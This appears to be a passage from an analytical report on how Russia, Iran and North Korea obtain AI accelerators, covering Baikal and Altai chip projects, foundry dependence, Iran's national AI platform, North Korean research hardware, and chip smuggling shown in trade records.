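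US sanctions already cover SMIC, so Washington has fewer penalties left to threaten it with. A foundry can also protect itself by accepting a Russian order through a Chinese intermediary and not asking whose design it is. Small, discreet batches are therefore more likely than an open contract for hundreds of thousands of processors.

Baikal's experience since 2024 fits that pattern. In August 2025 Russian makers of storage systems said the company had promised them tens of thousands of Baikal-M processors and newer Baikal-L laptop chips by the end of the year, according to Censor.net's *Експеримент провалився*. But the company then ended a three-year trial in which GS Nanotech, a plant in Kaliningrad, packaged foreign-made Baikal-M dies. Although up to 85% of the finished chips had worked, the plant was assembling only dozens a month, and Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said there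 were not enough dies to continue.

The shortage had not ended by spring 2026. The Katyusha Group, a Russian printer maker, suspended supplies of a print server because it could not get enough Baikal processors, according to www1.ru's *100 million rubles down the drain for import substitution* (2026). Urusov's forecast that Chinese foundries would refuse Russian work was probably wrong for small batches, but it has held so far for server and desktop processors made in volume.

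### The accelerator projects

Baikal is developing two accelerators. One, the Baikal-AI-E1000, is meant for robots, drones and industrial cameras, and would compete with Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX module. It would run at up to 2 GHz and draw no more than 30 watts. Baikal showed the chip's computing core recognising people in live video at an exhibition in autumn 2026, according to *«Байкал Электроникс» готовит Baikal-AI-E1* (Dexter, 2026).

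The demonstration ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire to imitate another design and find errors before paying for masks. *Baikal builds Russia's Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026) describes the demonstration as a move from a roadmap to working hardware. It shows that the logic works and that Baikal has the compiler and other software needed to run existing vision models. The demonstration can't establish the final chip's speed or power use, which depend on the layout and the foundry.

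The Baikal-AI-D1000 is a data-centre card intended to compete with Nvidia's L40S. Baikal promises 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is half the speed of an H100, or 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The card would have 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory and cost about $10,000. According to ServerNews' *«Байкал Электроникс» готовит ИИ-ускорители с FP8-производительностью до 1 Пфлопс*, it would use GDDR, the memory found on gaming cards. GDDR is slower than HBM but much easier for a company under sanctions to obtain.

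Both chips are supposed to run unmodified programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Evdokimov says they would be the first Russian chips to do so. Most AI developers already know CUDA, and Russian developers could keep their existing code. Alexander Timoshenko of Троичные технологии called the decision to support CUDA pragmatic, but told CNews that Baikal would need a much lower price or software that runs only on its chips to compete on the open market.

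Baikal plans to release both chips in 2029 or 2030. In 2023 a former MCST employee estimated that Baikal's AI project would take three years and could cost 2 billion roubles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs*. Three years later the smaller chip exists only on an FPGA, and the larger one is at an earlier stage.

The D1000's promised speed of 500 trillion operations a second would also require an advanced process. Nvidia's V100, with a die of about 815 mm² made at 12 nm, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The A100, with a slightly larger die made at 7 nm, performs 312 trillion, or 624 trillion if half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. A single-die D1000 would therefore need at least a 7 nm process, and probably a finer one if Baikal's figure does not assume skipped zeros. The 16 nm process used for Elbrus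 chips would not be enough. SMIC can make 7 nm chips, but Huawei and other Chinese designers compete for that capacity.

If Baikal did get access to an advanced Chinese fab, it would need few wafers. Ten thousand D1000 cards would match 5,000 H100s in arithmetic and take about 300 wafers, assuming 800 mm² dies and a 50% yield. NM-Tech would have to process 30,000 smaller wafers at 90 nm to produce the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s, after allowing for slow links. A few hundred wafers from the Chinese fab would therefore do more for Russian AI than a large share of Zelenograd's output.

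Unlike Baikal's accelerators, the Altai chip already exists as a prototype. It is a neuromorphic chip, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as brain cells do, and use little power between pulses. *Russia unveils 'Altai' neuromorphic chip to challenge US in low-power AI* (Aris, 2026) describes the 28 nm prototype from Motive NT, a Novosibirsk company backed by the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. The developers say it can process up to 2,200 video frames a second on less than half a watt, and they suggest using it in cheap drones, sensor networks and electronic warfare.

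Altai has 131,072 neurons and about 67 million connections between them. If each connection stored one parameter, a language model with a billion parameters would need about 15 chips. The model would also first have to be adapted to work with pulses. The chip is much better suited to recognising objects in a drone's camera image.

It is also the easiest of these designs to manufacture, because many foundries offer 28 nm, including several in China. Aris reports that Motive NT might instead adapt the chip to an older Russian process. At 90 nm the same area would hold only about a tenth of the circuitry, but a smaller network might be enough for a simple recognition task. If the chip were made in Russia, no foreign government could stop production by pressuring a foundry.

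In 2024 the Russian server maker Fplus announced an AI system for a different niche. Its managing partner, Alexey Melnikov, recommended such products for classified or personal data that must be kept secure but need not be processed quickly, although the headline of www1.ru's *Для работы с ИИ: В России создадут «убийцу» видеокарт Nvidia* (2024) called the system a "killer" of Nvidia's cards.

### What control of the foundry allows

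The 150,000 Baikal-M chips seized in Taiwan outnumber all the processors Baikal had sold by the end of 2024. Although Baikal designed the chips, Taiwan decided whether Russia could have them. Beijing would have the same power over a Russian-designed accelerator made at SMIC, and could stop production, limit the quantity or demand something in return.

This control ends when the chips leave the factory. A foundry makes the circuits its customer designs, and a Russian designer has no reason to include a location check or an expiring licence. An agreement on chips could therefore require China to refuse Russian orders, or to count and report the wafers, but it could not easily control the finished accelerators.

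Chip governance would also have to deal with false labels. In early 2026 the Russian company Tramplin Electronics presented a processor called Irtysh as its own. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that its die was almost certainly identical to that of the LS3C6000, made by the Chinese company Loongson. Markings dated the chips to the third week of 2026, less than a year after Tramplin was founded, which is too little time to develop a server processor. In July Tramplin received permission to sell Loongson servers in Russia, according to CNews' *Разработчик процессора «Иртыш» получил разрешение на продажу китайских серверов Loongson в России* (2026).

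The same methods could settle where the Elbrus chips came from. A recent date code on the package would be some evidence of recent manufacture, though a company can package old dies years later. A photograph of the die would be better evidence, because a design moved from TSMC to SMIC would have a visibly different layout. An unchanged layout would suggest leftover stock or a proxy order.

A single new chip would not prove volume production, but deliveries of tens of thousands of Elbrus-16S or Baikal-S processors year after year would, because they would exceed any plausible leftover stock. Equipment makers would also stop suspending products for lack of supply. Large deliveries of the Baikal-L would be especially informative because TSMC never mass-produced it. The first sign of D1000 production should come well before any delivery, since Baikal must choose a foundry and obtain the design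 rules for its process before it can finish the layout.

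## What Iran and North Korea can make and what they run on

Iran and North Korea run AI on foreign chips, and there is no good evidence that either country can make an accelerator. Iranian officials expected their national AI platform to have the computing power of about 400 H100s in 2026, but an attack in April damaged the building that houses it. North Korean researchers have published experiments that used Nvidia cards from 2016 and 2018. Hackers working for both states also use American AI services, which they can use without accelerators of their own. There is less evidence on these two countries than on Russia, and much of it comes from governments in conflict with one another.

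### Iranian chipmaking

Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice president for science and technology, has said the country is setting up its own chip production through the Sahand National Project. Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site, found little about the project online, and its article gives neither a process node nor a production volume. "Chip production" could mean a fab or a workshop that packages imported dies, so Afshin's remark alone is evidence only of an ambition.

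On 26 March 2026, about a month into the US-Israeli war against Iran, two senior Trump administration officials said that SMIC had sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military. According to Reuters' *US officials say China's SMIC sent chip tools to Iran* (2026), the deliveries began about a year earlier. One official saw no reason to think they had stopped and said the work "almost certainly" included training in SMIC's technology. One of the officials said the tools had gone to Iran's "military industrial complex" and could be used for any electronics that need chips.

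The officials did not say whether the tools were of American origin. If they were, the shipments would probably breach US sanctions. Reuters also did not report what kind of tools SMIC sent, how many, or which process they were for. SMIC did not respond to Reuters or AFP. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was "not familiar with the situation", then added, without elaborating, that such reports had all proved false after verification, according to The Straits Times' *China blasts ‘false’ news after report says chipmaker SMIC supplying Iran*.

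The allegation therefore rests on two anonymous officials whose government was at war with Iran and had spent years trying to slow SMIC's progress. They may well have seen good intelligence, and Lin's denial was vague. But without a shipping record, a photograph or a named machine, nobody outside the two governments can check the allegation.

Even if the officials are right, the tools may have little to do with AI. Chipmaking tools range from lithography machines to the saws that cut finished wafers into dies. SMIC could not have sent an EUV machine, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell any to China, and SMIC needs its best conventional machines for its own advanced production. It could most easily spare equipment for older processes, which are suited to making microcontrollers, power transistors and sensors. Missiles and drones need many of these parts, so old tools could help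 Iran's military without bringing the country much closer to making an AI accelerator.

Suppose Iran had a complete production line that could process 1,000 wafers of 200 mm a month at 90 nm, one-fifteenth of the capacity that NM-Tech plans in Zelenograd. By the same arithmetic as for NM-Tech, the line would make about 2,400 H100-equivalents a year on paper if half the dies worked, or 240 if 5% did, before losses from packaging and slow connections. The higher figure is six times the 400 H100s that Iran hoped to have in its national platform. But the officials did not describe a complete line, and NM-Tech's unfinished Fab-200 shows that getting one to work can take well over a decade. Training from SMIC might help Iran go faster, but the country would still need a steady supply of spare parts, photoresist and gases.

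This mostly fits the view that Iran is only a buyer, since it would buy its tools from a Chinese company that Beijing can control. But it exposes a gap in Scher and Thiergart's plan for verifying an agreement on chips. They propose monitoring existing fabs and tracking EUV machines, and neither would detect a shipment of older tools.

### The national AI platform and the GPU farm

Iran's main AI computing project is a national platform on which companies and ministries can build AI services. Officials also promised a "GPU farm", a data centre full of accelerators for AI work. Afshin initially announced plans to open the country's first GPU data centre by 2025. Data Center Dynamics could not determine which chips it would use, but noted that Iran has long smuggled in computer equipment for the government and for Bitcoin mining.

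On 15 March 2025 Afshin unveiled a prototype of the platform, built with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and promised the final version for March 2026. He said sanctions would come too late because Iran had "already obtained this technology". A colleague said the platform relied on no foreign AI service and would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports these remarks and cites a European Union report on AI and repression, which found that Iran's AI development depended on imported hardware, mainly from the United Arab Emirates but also from China, Turkey and India. The platform may well be independent of foreign websites, but it could still depend on foreign chips. Russian claims about "domestic computing power" are ambiguous in the same way.

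Later, apparently in the summer of 2025, Afshin said Iran had obtained the equipment for the GPU farm and would have all of it running by late September. He allowed for a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances", according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. Israel and Iran had fought a twelve-day war that June.

The platform did start working, at least on a small scale. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* (2026), an article in a pan-Arab newspaper, describes its development. In April 2025 engineers switched on a network linking the servers at 400 gigabits a second, and finished testing it in August. By September developers had produced more than 20 language models, mainly for Persian and specialist data. Selected companies and universities got limited trial access in October. The platform eventually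 served 50 to 60 organisations, and its developers worked on assistants for government bodies, including one for the oil ministry.

Officials expected its capacity to reach 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10^17 operations a second, by 2026. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 400 H100s, which would fill 50 standard servers and draw roughly half a megawatt. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast, it equals only about 200. Even 400 H100s would need about two years of continuous training to reach the European threshold, but they would be enough to adapt a downloaded model to Persian and run it for a few dozen organisations.

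In April 2026 an attack hit the platform's building at Sharif University. The Fars news agency said the attack had struck the university's data centre, which supported the platform and thousands of other services. Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the weapon was a bunker-busting bomb. The university's president said one building was damaged and promised to rebuild.

Officials later said that the core of the platform and its software had survived and that they would redevelop it "over the next few days". They also planned to recover processing capacity with the help of private companies, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. That suggests the hardware was damaged more than the software, although officials did not say how many chips they had lost. It is unclear whether the platform has returned to its earlier capacity, or whether the GPU farm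 ever ran in full. Iranian officials also said they wanted a more resilient approach, which could mean spreading the chips across private data centres. That would make the chips harder to bomb and harder for inspectors to count.

Iran can apparently import far more equipment than the platform required. CircleID's *Iran Nears Completion of Internet Kill Switch Amid Protests, Says Iran International* describes a data centre with 400 server racks under an office building near Tehran, built to keep banking, payments and other services running during an internet shutdown. According to Iran International's unnamed sources, Huawei secretly supplied equipment for it, which arrived in 24 containers. Huawei did not respond to questions. The article does not mention AI accelerators, and banking software runs on ordinary servers. But 50 accelerator servers, enough for all of Iran's planned AI capacity,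 would fit into one or two containers.

### AI in Iranian weapons and surveillance

Iranian commanders have said for years that their drones, missiles and boats use AI. The 2026 war gave opponents a chance to check these claims by examining the wreckage. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, compares the claims with the evidence up to June.

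| System | Iranian claim | Evidence by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-161 drone | AI helps it find targets and coordinate | Perhaps used in the war; no AI parts reported from wreckage |
| Arash-2 drone | Navigates by AI; hit Israel's Ben Gurion Airport in March 2026 | Neither the AI nor the strike confirmed |
| Five types of missile and bomb | AI-enhanced | No confirmed use of AI; wartime statements did not mention it |
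| Drone boats and underwater drones | Attack and return on their own | Explosive boats hit shipping, probably under remote control or on preset routes |

The best physical evidence of AI in an Iranian design comes from Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists examined a modified Shahed that Russia had launched and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module connected to a thermal camera. The pair let the drone recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. Recorded Future found no public report of a similar module in any drone that Iran itself launched between 28 February and 1 June 2026.

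Iran may have received Russian-made copies of its Shahed drone that use AI. Unconfirmed photographs from Dubai show wreckage with a Cyrillic marking from a Russian drone factory, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had supplied parts to improve the Shahed's communications, navigation and targeting. Recorded Future considers it plausible that some of the transferred drones could use AI. If so, Iran's most advanced military AI would have come from Russia and would run on American chips.

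Iran's wartime silence about AI in its missiles is more informative than the lack of wreckage. Before the war, Alireza Tangsiri, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and other officers regularly praised their AI-enhanced weapons. Once the fighting began, the Guards boasted about hypersonic warheads and massed salvos but did not mention AI. Tangsiri had made most of the earlier claims, so his death in an Israeli strike on 26 March may explain some of this silence. Even so, the Guards would have had good reason to announce it if the technology had succeeded.

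Surveillance is much better documented. Leaked Russian and Iranian company records, published by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, indicate that Iranian security bodies have used the Russian face-recognition system FindFace since August 2019. The software can search for a face and map whom that person meets. A company headed by a member of the Revolutionary Guards distributed the licences, and a video shows the software in use in a Tehran metro station. Recorded Future thinks the authorities very likely used it when they crushed the protests of January 2026, but nobody has verified this directly. Many of the cameras came from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Tiandy.

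Face recognition supports the view that a few chips are enough, because a trained system needs little computing power to compare a face with a stored list. The chips may also be the least important import, since Iran obtained the trained software from Russia and the cameras from China, and the training, which takes much more computing power, was done elsewhere.

Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that the Chinese company Chang Guang trained the AI on 16 A800s before it sold a satellite to Iran, which used the satellite to target US bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Iran's use of the satellite does not prove that it also used the AI. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed, so 16 of them have about as much computing power as five H100s.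 A control that begins at hundreds of accelerators would not have covered this project, and the chips were not in Iran.

Iranian hackers need still less hardware. Google reported in February 2026 that one group was using its Gemini model to write and debug malicious software, and OpenAI had earlier caught another using ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment. Recorded Future concludes that AI has made Iranian hackers faster without giving them fundamentally new abilities. It sees the clearest benefit in propaganda. One group that has the Iranian government as a customer says it can produce a two-minute animated video in about a day. American companies can close the accounts of users like these, a form of control that does not depend on where accelerators are sold.

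### North Korea's semiconductor factory

North Korea tried to build a chip industry in the 1980s with help from the United Nations. After the UN Development Programme began work in Pyongyang in 1979, the government asked it for an integrated circuit factory. Western companies hesitated to bid because of Cold War controls on technology exports to communist states. *The Information Technology Industry in North Korea* (Komiyama, 2019) reports that an Indian company with close ties to the Indian government built the plant and handed it over in the winter of 1986.

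North Korea's Pyongyang Semiconductor Factory began as a prototype plant and expanded to regular production in 1989, according to *Pyongyang Semiconductor Factory* by NTI, a US organisation that studies nuclear and other weapons threats. The project's final report describes a plant for digital bipolar circuits, which use a different kind of transistor from modern processors. Komiyama says the plant succeeded in making small-scale integrated circuits, a term engineers usually use for chips with at most about a hundred transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.

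The factory never became a successful business. Indian and North Korean engineers had trouble understanding each other, and the electricity supply was unstable. The more basic problem, according to Komiyama, is that no country can run a chip industry alone, because the industry needs foreign equipment and materials and a mass market. A long-term plan announced in 2006 aimed to make North Korea a major software developer and put little emphasis on chips. Komiyama infers that the government had quietly given up on making chips as a business some time after 2001.

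The plant may still have served the military. US and South Korean government sources say it makes electronic parts for missiles, and NTI considers this almost certainly correct. But NTI calls the country's chipmaking relatively backward. A defector who worked at another factory from 1986 to 1993 said North Korea was buying circuits for rockets, tanks and submarines from Japan and the Soviet Union (later Russia).

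Most of this information is more than twenty years old. North Korea could have built something better in secret since then, but it would have needed equipment and materials from abroad, and Komiyama found in 2019 that it still relied heavily on foreign processors and memory. Of the three countries, North Korea comes closest to being only a buyer. Komiyama also suggests that the failed policy may have unintentionally supplied the country's hacking programme with skilled engineers, because the government had trained many of them for an industry that could not employ them.

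### Which chips North Korean researchers use

North Korean scientists sometimes name their equipment in academic papers, and the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state research institute, has used these papers to study what the country has. Its first report, in November 2025, found that several papers named Nvidia GPUs or described experiments that depended on such hardware, according to Segye Ilbo's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성”*.

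Some coverage of that report got the card's name wrong. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, calls it the GeForce RTX 2700, a model Nvidia has never sold. The institute's next report, in June 2026, lists the GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, so somebody almost certainly swapped two digits. Patrick's headline also overstates the findings he describes, which concern pattern recognition, speech processing and data optimisation.

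The June report covers papers from 2023 to 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Sciences. Besides the RTX 2070, the researchers used Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre accelerator from 2016, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, an article on the Taiwanese site ETtoday, summarises the institute's conclusions. North Korea has at least laboratory-scale servers and consumer graphics cards, but the papers do not show that it has built large AI infrastructure. The phone chip suggests that researchers train their programs on servers and also test them on small devices.

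A P100 performs about 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 50 of them equal one H100. The P100 is still fast enough for the work in the papers, which includes recognising faces, tracking several moving objects and synthesising speech. The researchers also focus on lighter programs that run well on weak hardware. An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a compressed language model with several billion parameters.

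Published papers probably understate what North Korea has, because a weapons laboratory with newer accelerators would have good reason not to name them in an international journal. The institute's Kim Min-jung believes that North Korea gets its chips through brokers in China, using shell companies, cryptocurrency payments, and shipping and financial networks in Southeast Asia. She warns that as the illicit trade in chips for China grows, North Korea can tap into it more easily. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. If one in a thousand of those had gone on to North Korea, it would have more computing power than Iran planned for its national platform.

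In November 2026 North Korea presented a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) reports that it refuses social and political questions and warns users that they are "fully responsible" for the consequences of using it. Its hardware is unknown. State media describe the model as home-grown, but developers could have adapted an open-weight model from abroad, and a chatbot with few users could run on a few old cards. The demonstration therefore shows little about how much computing power the country has.

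*김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a South Korean study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, identifies three structural limits: a shortage of data because the national network is closed, a shortage of energy, and inadequate hardware. A few smuggled servers would ease only the hardware problem.

### Rented and borrowed computing power

A North Korean researcher could rent accelerators over the internet instead of obtaining the hardware. Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies raised this possibility in 2024 in 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*. Ordinary cloud services offer A100s and H100s, and most sanctions and export controls were written for physical goods.

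One of Kim's examples is a 2022 North Korean paper on a war game. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. They rewarded the program for winning the battle, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Kim infers that they were modelling small battles between artillery units. He also found a 2023 paper on transfer learning by a researcher with the same name as the war game paper's lead author. Transfer learning means retraining an existing model for a new task, which takes much less data and computing power than training one from scratch. For example, a foreign model that recognises objects in aerial photographs could be retrained to recognise military vehicles.

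Even a small rental would speed up such work considerably. One server with eight H100s can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 400 P100s, so renting one for a week would give a laboratory as much computing as it gets from ten P100s in about nine months. A rental that small falls far below the threshold of the new US rule on remote access. Other sanctions already forbid American companies to serve North Korea, but a provider must first recognise that the customer is North Korean.

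38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes North Korean IT workers who get past identity checks and take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. In one job interview, a worker copied the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies with AI development jobs showed interest in him that day. The skills used to get past identity checks would also help someone open a cloud account through a shell company. Data Center Dynamics points out, however, that the 2024 analysis does not accuse any particular provider. The analysis identifies a weakness in the controls but does not document North Korea exploiting it.

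Hackers can also run AI on their own machines. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run downloadable models on a user's own computer. According to 24tv.ua's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ*, which cites Reuters, the group also had a system that searched stolen documents and added the relevant passages to a model's prompt. No AI company can stop this by closing an account. Small models run on ordinary computers, so Kimsuky is better evidence than any Iranian or North Korean weapon that a state can use AI for hostile purposes with very few chips.

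### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

Kim Sang-bae, in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a column in Korea JoongAng Daily, cites the theft as a leading example of the threat from North Korean AI. He accepts that the country lacks advanced chips, data and electricity and cannot develop cutting-edge models, but argues that it can still do disproportionate damage by equipping already dangerous hackers and weapons with limited AI. He also points to demonstrations in October 2026 of small AI models in drones, rocket launchers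 and cruise missiles, although the accounts of these come from Pyongyang's own announcements.

The security executive Ori Segal thinks AI mattered much less to the theft. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On his account, the thieves exploited Binance's own AI tool much as they might have exploited any other program with too much access.

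Segal's reading fits the known facts better. North Korean hackers were stealing cryptocurrency and using fake job offers long before they had language models. According to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*, INSS found no confirmed case, in a November 2026 report, of these hackers using AI to run an entire operation autonomously, from break-in to payment. AI does speed up parts of their work. Microsoft found that in August and September one group produced more than 100 decoy documents tailored to their targets, sometimes dozens within a few minutes. INSS puts North Korea's cyber force at about 8,400 people and expects AI to let small teams mount attacks that once needed many experts.

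The theft shows that a state without a chip industry can do enormous harm, but it is weak evidence that a few chips are enough to do it, because the thieves may not have needed any accelerators of their own. A complete ban on chip sales to North Korea would probably not have prevented the theft.

The theft matters more for what North Korea could buy. Suppose an H100 costs $50,000 on the black market, including its share of a server and the smuggler's profit. Then 5% of the stolen money would pay for about 6,300 H100s, about twice as many chips as NM-Tech's plant might realistically produce in a year. The H100s would draw about 8 megawatts, which even North Korea could probably spare for a military project. The thieves still have to launder the money, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the United States is trying to seize $1.2 billion of it. But lack of money is no longer a good explanation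 for why North Korea's laboratories depend on cards from 2016 and 2018, if they really do.

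## Western accelerators that reach sanctioned states

Published trade records suggest that Russia has bought roughly 8,000 to 12,500 H100-equivalents of Western AI hardware since 2022. That is about three to four times what NM-Tech's plant might realistically produce in a year, and between a fifth and a third of what it could produce in theory. Most of the total comes from a single series of shipments through India in 2024. The true total is probably higher, because traders often hide such goods from customs. Nobody seems to have published comparable records for Iran or North Korea.

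### Recorded shipments

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine, going further than US sanctions then required, according to Data Center Dynamics. Traders in other countries have since supplied its products there. The largest known case involved a drugmaker, Shreya Life Sciences of Mumbai. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2024) analysed export records from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD and found that the company exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The servers went to two Russian companies, Main Chain and I.S., and the exports were legal under Indian trade rules, according to Tom's Hardware.

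An XE9680 holds eight accelerators, from either Nvidia or AMD. The specifications available for 998 of the servers list H100s, for a total of 7,984 chips. If the other 113 servers all contained AMD's MI300X, which is about 1.3 times as fast, the total would be about 9,200 H100-equivalents. TechSpot gives an average price of $260,000 per server, or $32,500 per accelerator. Legitimate buyers paid about the same for a full machine at the time, which suggests that the servers arrived with all their chips. The whole series was worth roughly $300 million.

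An operator who connected all those H100s in one cluster could train a model to the European threshold in about five weeks, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The recipients were trading companies, which normally resell what they buy, and Bloomberg's records do not show any later sales. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that shell companies without a website or phone number handle shipments of server parts to Russia. The paperwork names mid-sized resellers as the buyers, but the final customers are often much larger companies.

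Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, published a broader investigation in December 2026. Its journalists searched customs data and found that at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products had entered Russia after February 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*. Most of the products were already under US or EU sanctions when they were shipped. More than 300 companies sold them, most often from China but also from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Most of these companies made only one such shipment.

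That averages no more than $360,000 per company, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. It also shows why blacklisting sellers has so little effect, since a company that has already made its only sale loses little by being listed. The United States or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the companies, according to 1news.az's *Yle*.

A few shipments passed through the EU. The Finnish company Luminor at least once sent Nvidia chips to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. Finnish authorities have charged Luminor's head with breaking sanctions, which he denies. Another Finnish company, Finnlife, appears in the documents as the logistics agent for a cargo of Nvidia computer equipment that went to Mayak from Turkey. Its owner says it broke no sanctions and that EU customs officers cleared all its cargoes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія в обхід санкцій закупила чипів Nvidia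 на понад 100 млн євро*.

The main gap in Yle's findings is that nobody knows which Nvidia products the $108 million bought. At the Indian exporter's price, it would buy about 3,300 H100s. Grey-market prices can be higher. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese company's $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each. That is $50,000 per accelerator, and at that price Yle's total would buy about 2,200. But the goods may have included few data-centre accelerators or none. The same sum would buy about 43,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards at $2,500 each. On paper, their combined arithmetic throughput would equal that of some 7,000 H100s, but each card has less than a third of an H100's memory and no fast link to other cards.

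### Advertised servers

In November 2026 WireScreen, a firm that analyses Chinese corporate records, reported that several Chinese companies claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes the main example, Foshan Runli Technology. Runli opened a Russian-language Telegram channel in July 2023, and WireScreen counted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips posted there since November 2025.

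On 12 October 2026 Runli offered 80 servers with eight Nvidia B300s each. It said they were in Malaysia and that it would ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia. The B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, performs 2.25 to 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so the 640 chips would equal 1,440 to 1,600 H100s. Runli's other advertisements were much smaller. In September it offered one B300 server, and on 12 October it also listed two Lenovo servers with eight H200s each.

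The offer was worth about $80 million at the Chinese grey-market price. Reuters found in April that a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). The Chinese price is $50,000 to $56,000 per H100-equivalent, close to the figure Liu's example implies, so $50,000 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a smuggled H100-equivalent.

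WireScreen could not confirm that Runli ever delivered a restricted Nvidia chip. Trade records show that Runli has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years, some from Hong Kong, but they do not identify who made the processors. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics firm that says it supplies equipment under state defence orders. This export history makes Runli's offer more credible than an anonymous post. But a broker can advertise servers it hopes to find once a buyer pays, and several brokers can advertise the same ones, so counting offers as sales would inflate the total. The confirmed figure therefore excludes the 80 servers.

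A message obtained by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus suggests that supply was tight that autumn. In it, a Chinese factory asked an American computer company for H100s and H200s on behalf of Russian customers. The company refused because its staff would have gone to prison. RBC-Ukraine reports that Chinese middlemen had exhausted their own market and were looking elsewhere. One message is weak evidence of a general shortage, but Russian buyers do have to compete with Chinese companies that will pay nearly twice the American price.

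### Why the figures seem to conflict

The Wall Street Journal found in United Nations trade data that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92%, according to the Journal's article in To Vima. Yet Bloomberg found that $300 million of AI servers reached Russia from India in 2024.

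Both findings can be right, because customs officials classify a chip and a server containing it as different goods. In the international system, integrated circuits come under heading 8542, complete computers under 8471, and computer parts such as graphics cards usually under 8473. The Journal's percentages imply that it did not count the Indian servers. It attributed 92% of the imports to China and Hong Kong, so for $300 million of Indian servers to fit into the remaining 8%, the total would have to be at least $3.75 billion, and the prewar total more than $20 billion. Russia imported only $1.7 billion of chips of every kind in the first nine months of 2023, according to Forsal.pl's *Sankcje dziurawe jak sito*, a Polish account of customs data obtained by Bloomberg.

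Yle's total also seems too low compared with Bloomberg's. The 998 servers known to contain H100s cost about $260 million, more than twice what Yle found for all Nvidia products in almost five years. Customs forms for these servers probably list Dell as the manufacturer, so a search for Nvidia goods misses them. If so, the two sets of shipments hardly overlap and can be added together.

Mislabelling makes the fall in imports look steeper than it was. Russia's customs service recorded 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before. But Rikor, one Russian computer maker, told the newspaper Kommersant that it had bought more than 120,000 that year, about 30% more than in 2023, though it has an interest in reassuring its customers about supply. A Russian executive quoted by TechSpot said that delivery documents often omit the word "processor". These were ordinary CPUs,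 but a trader can mislabel an accelerator in the same way. The UN data have this weakness too. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so the Journal probably had to rely on what other countries reported sending there.

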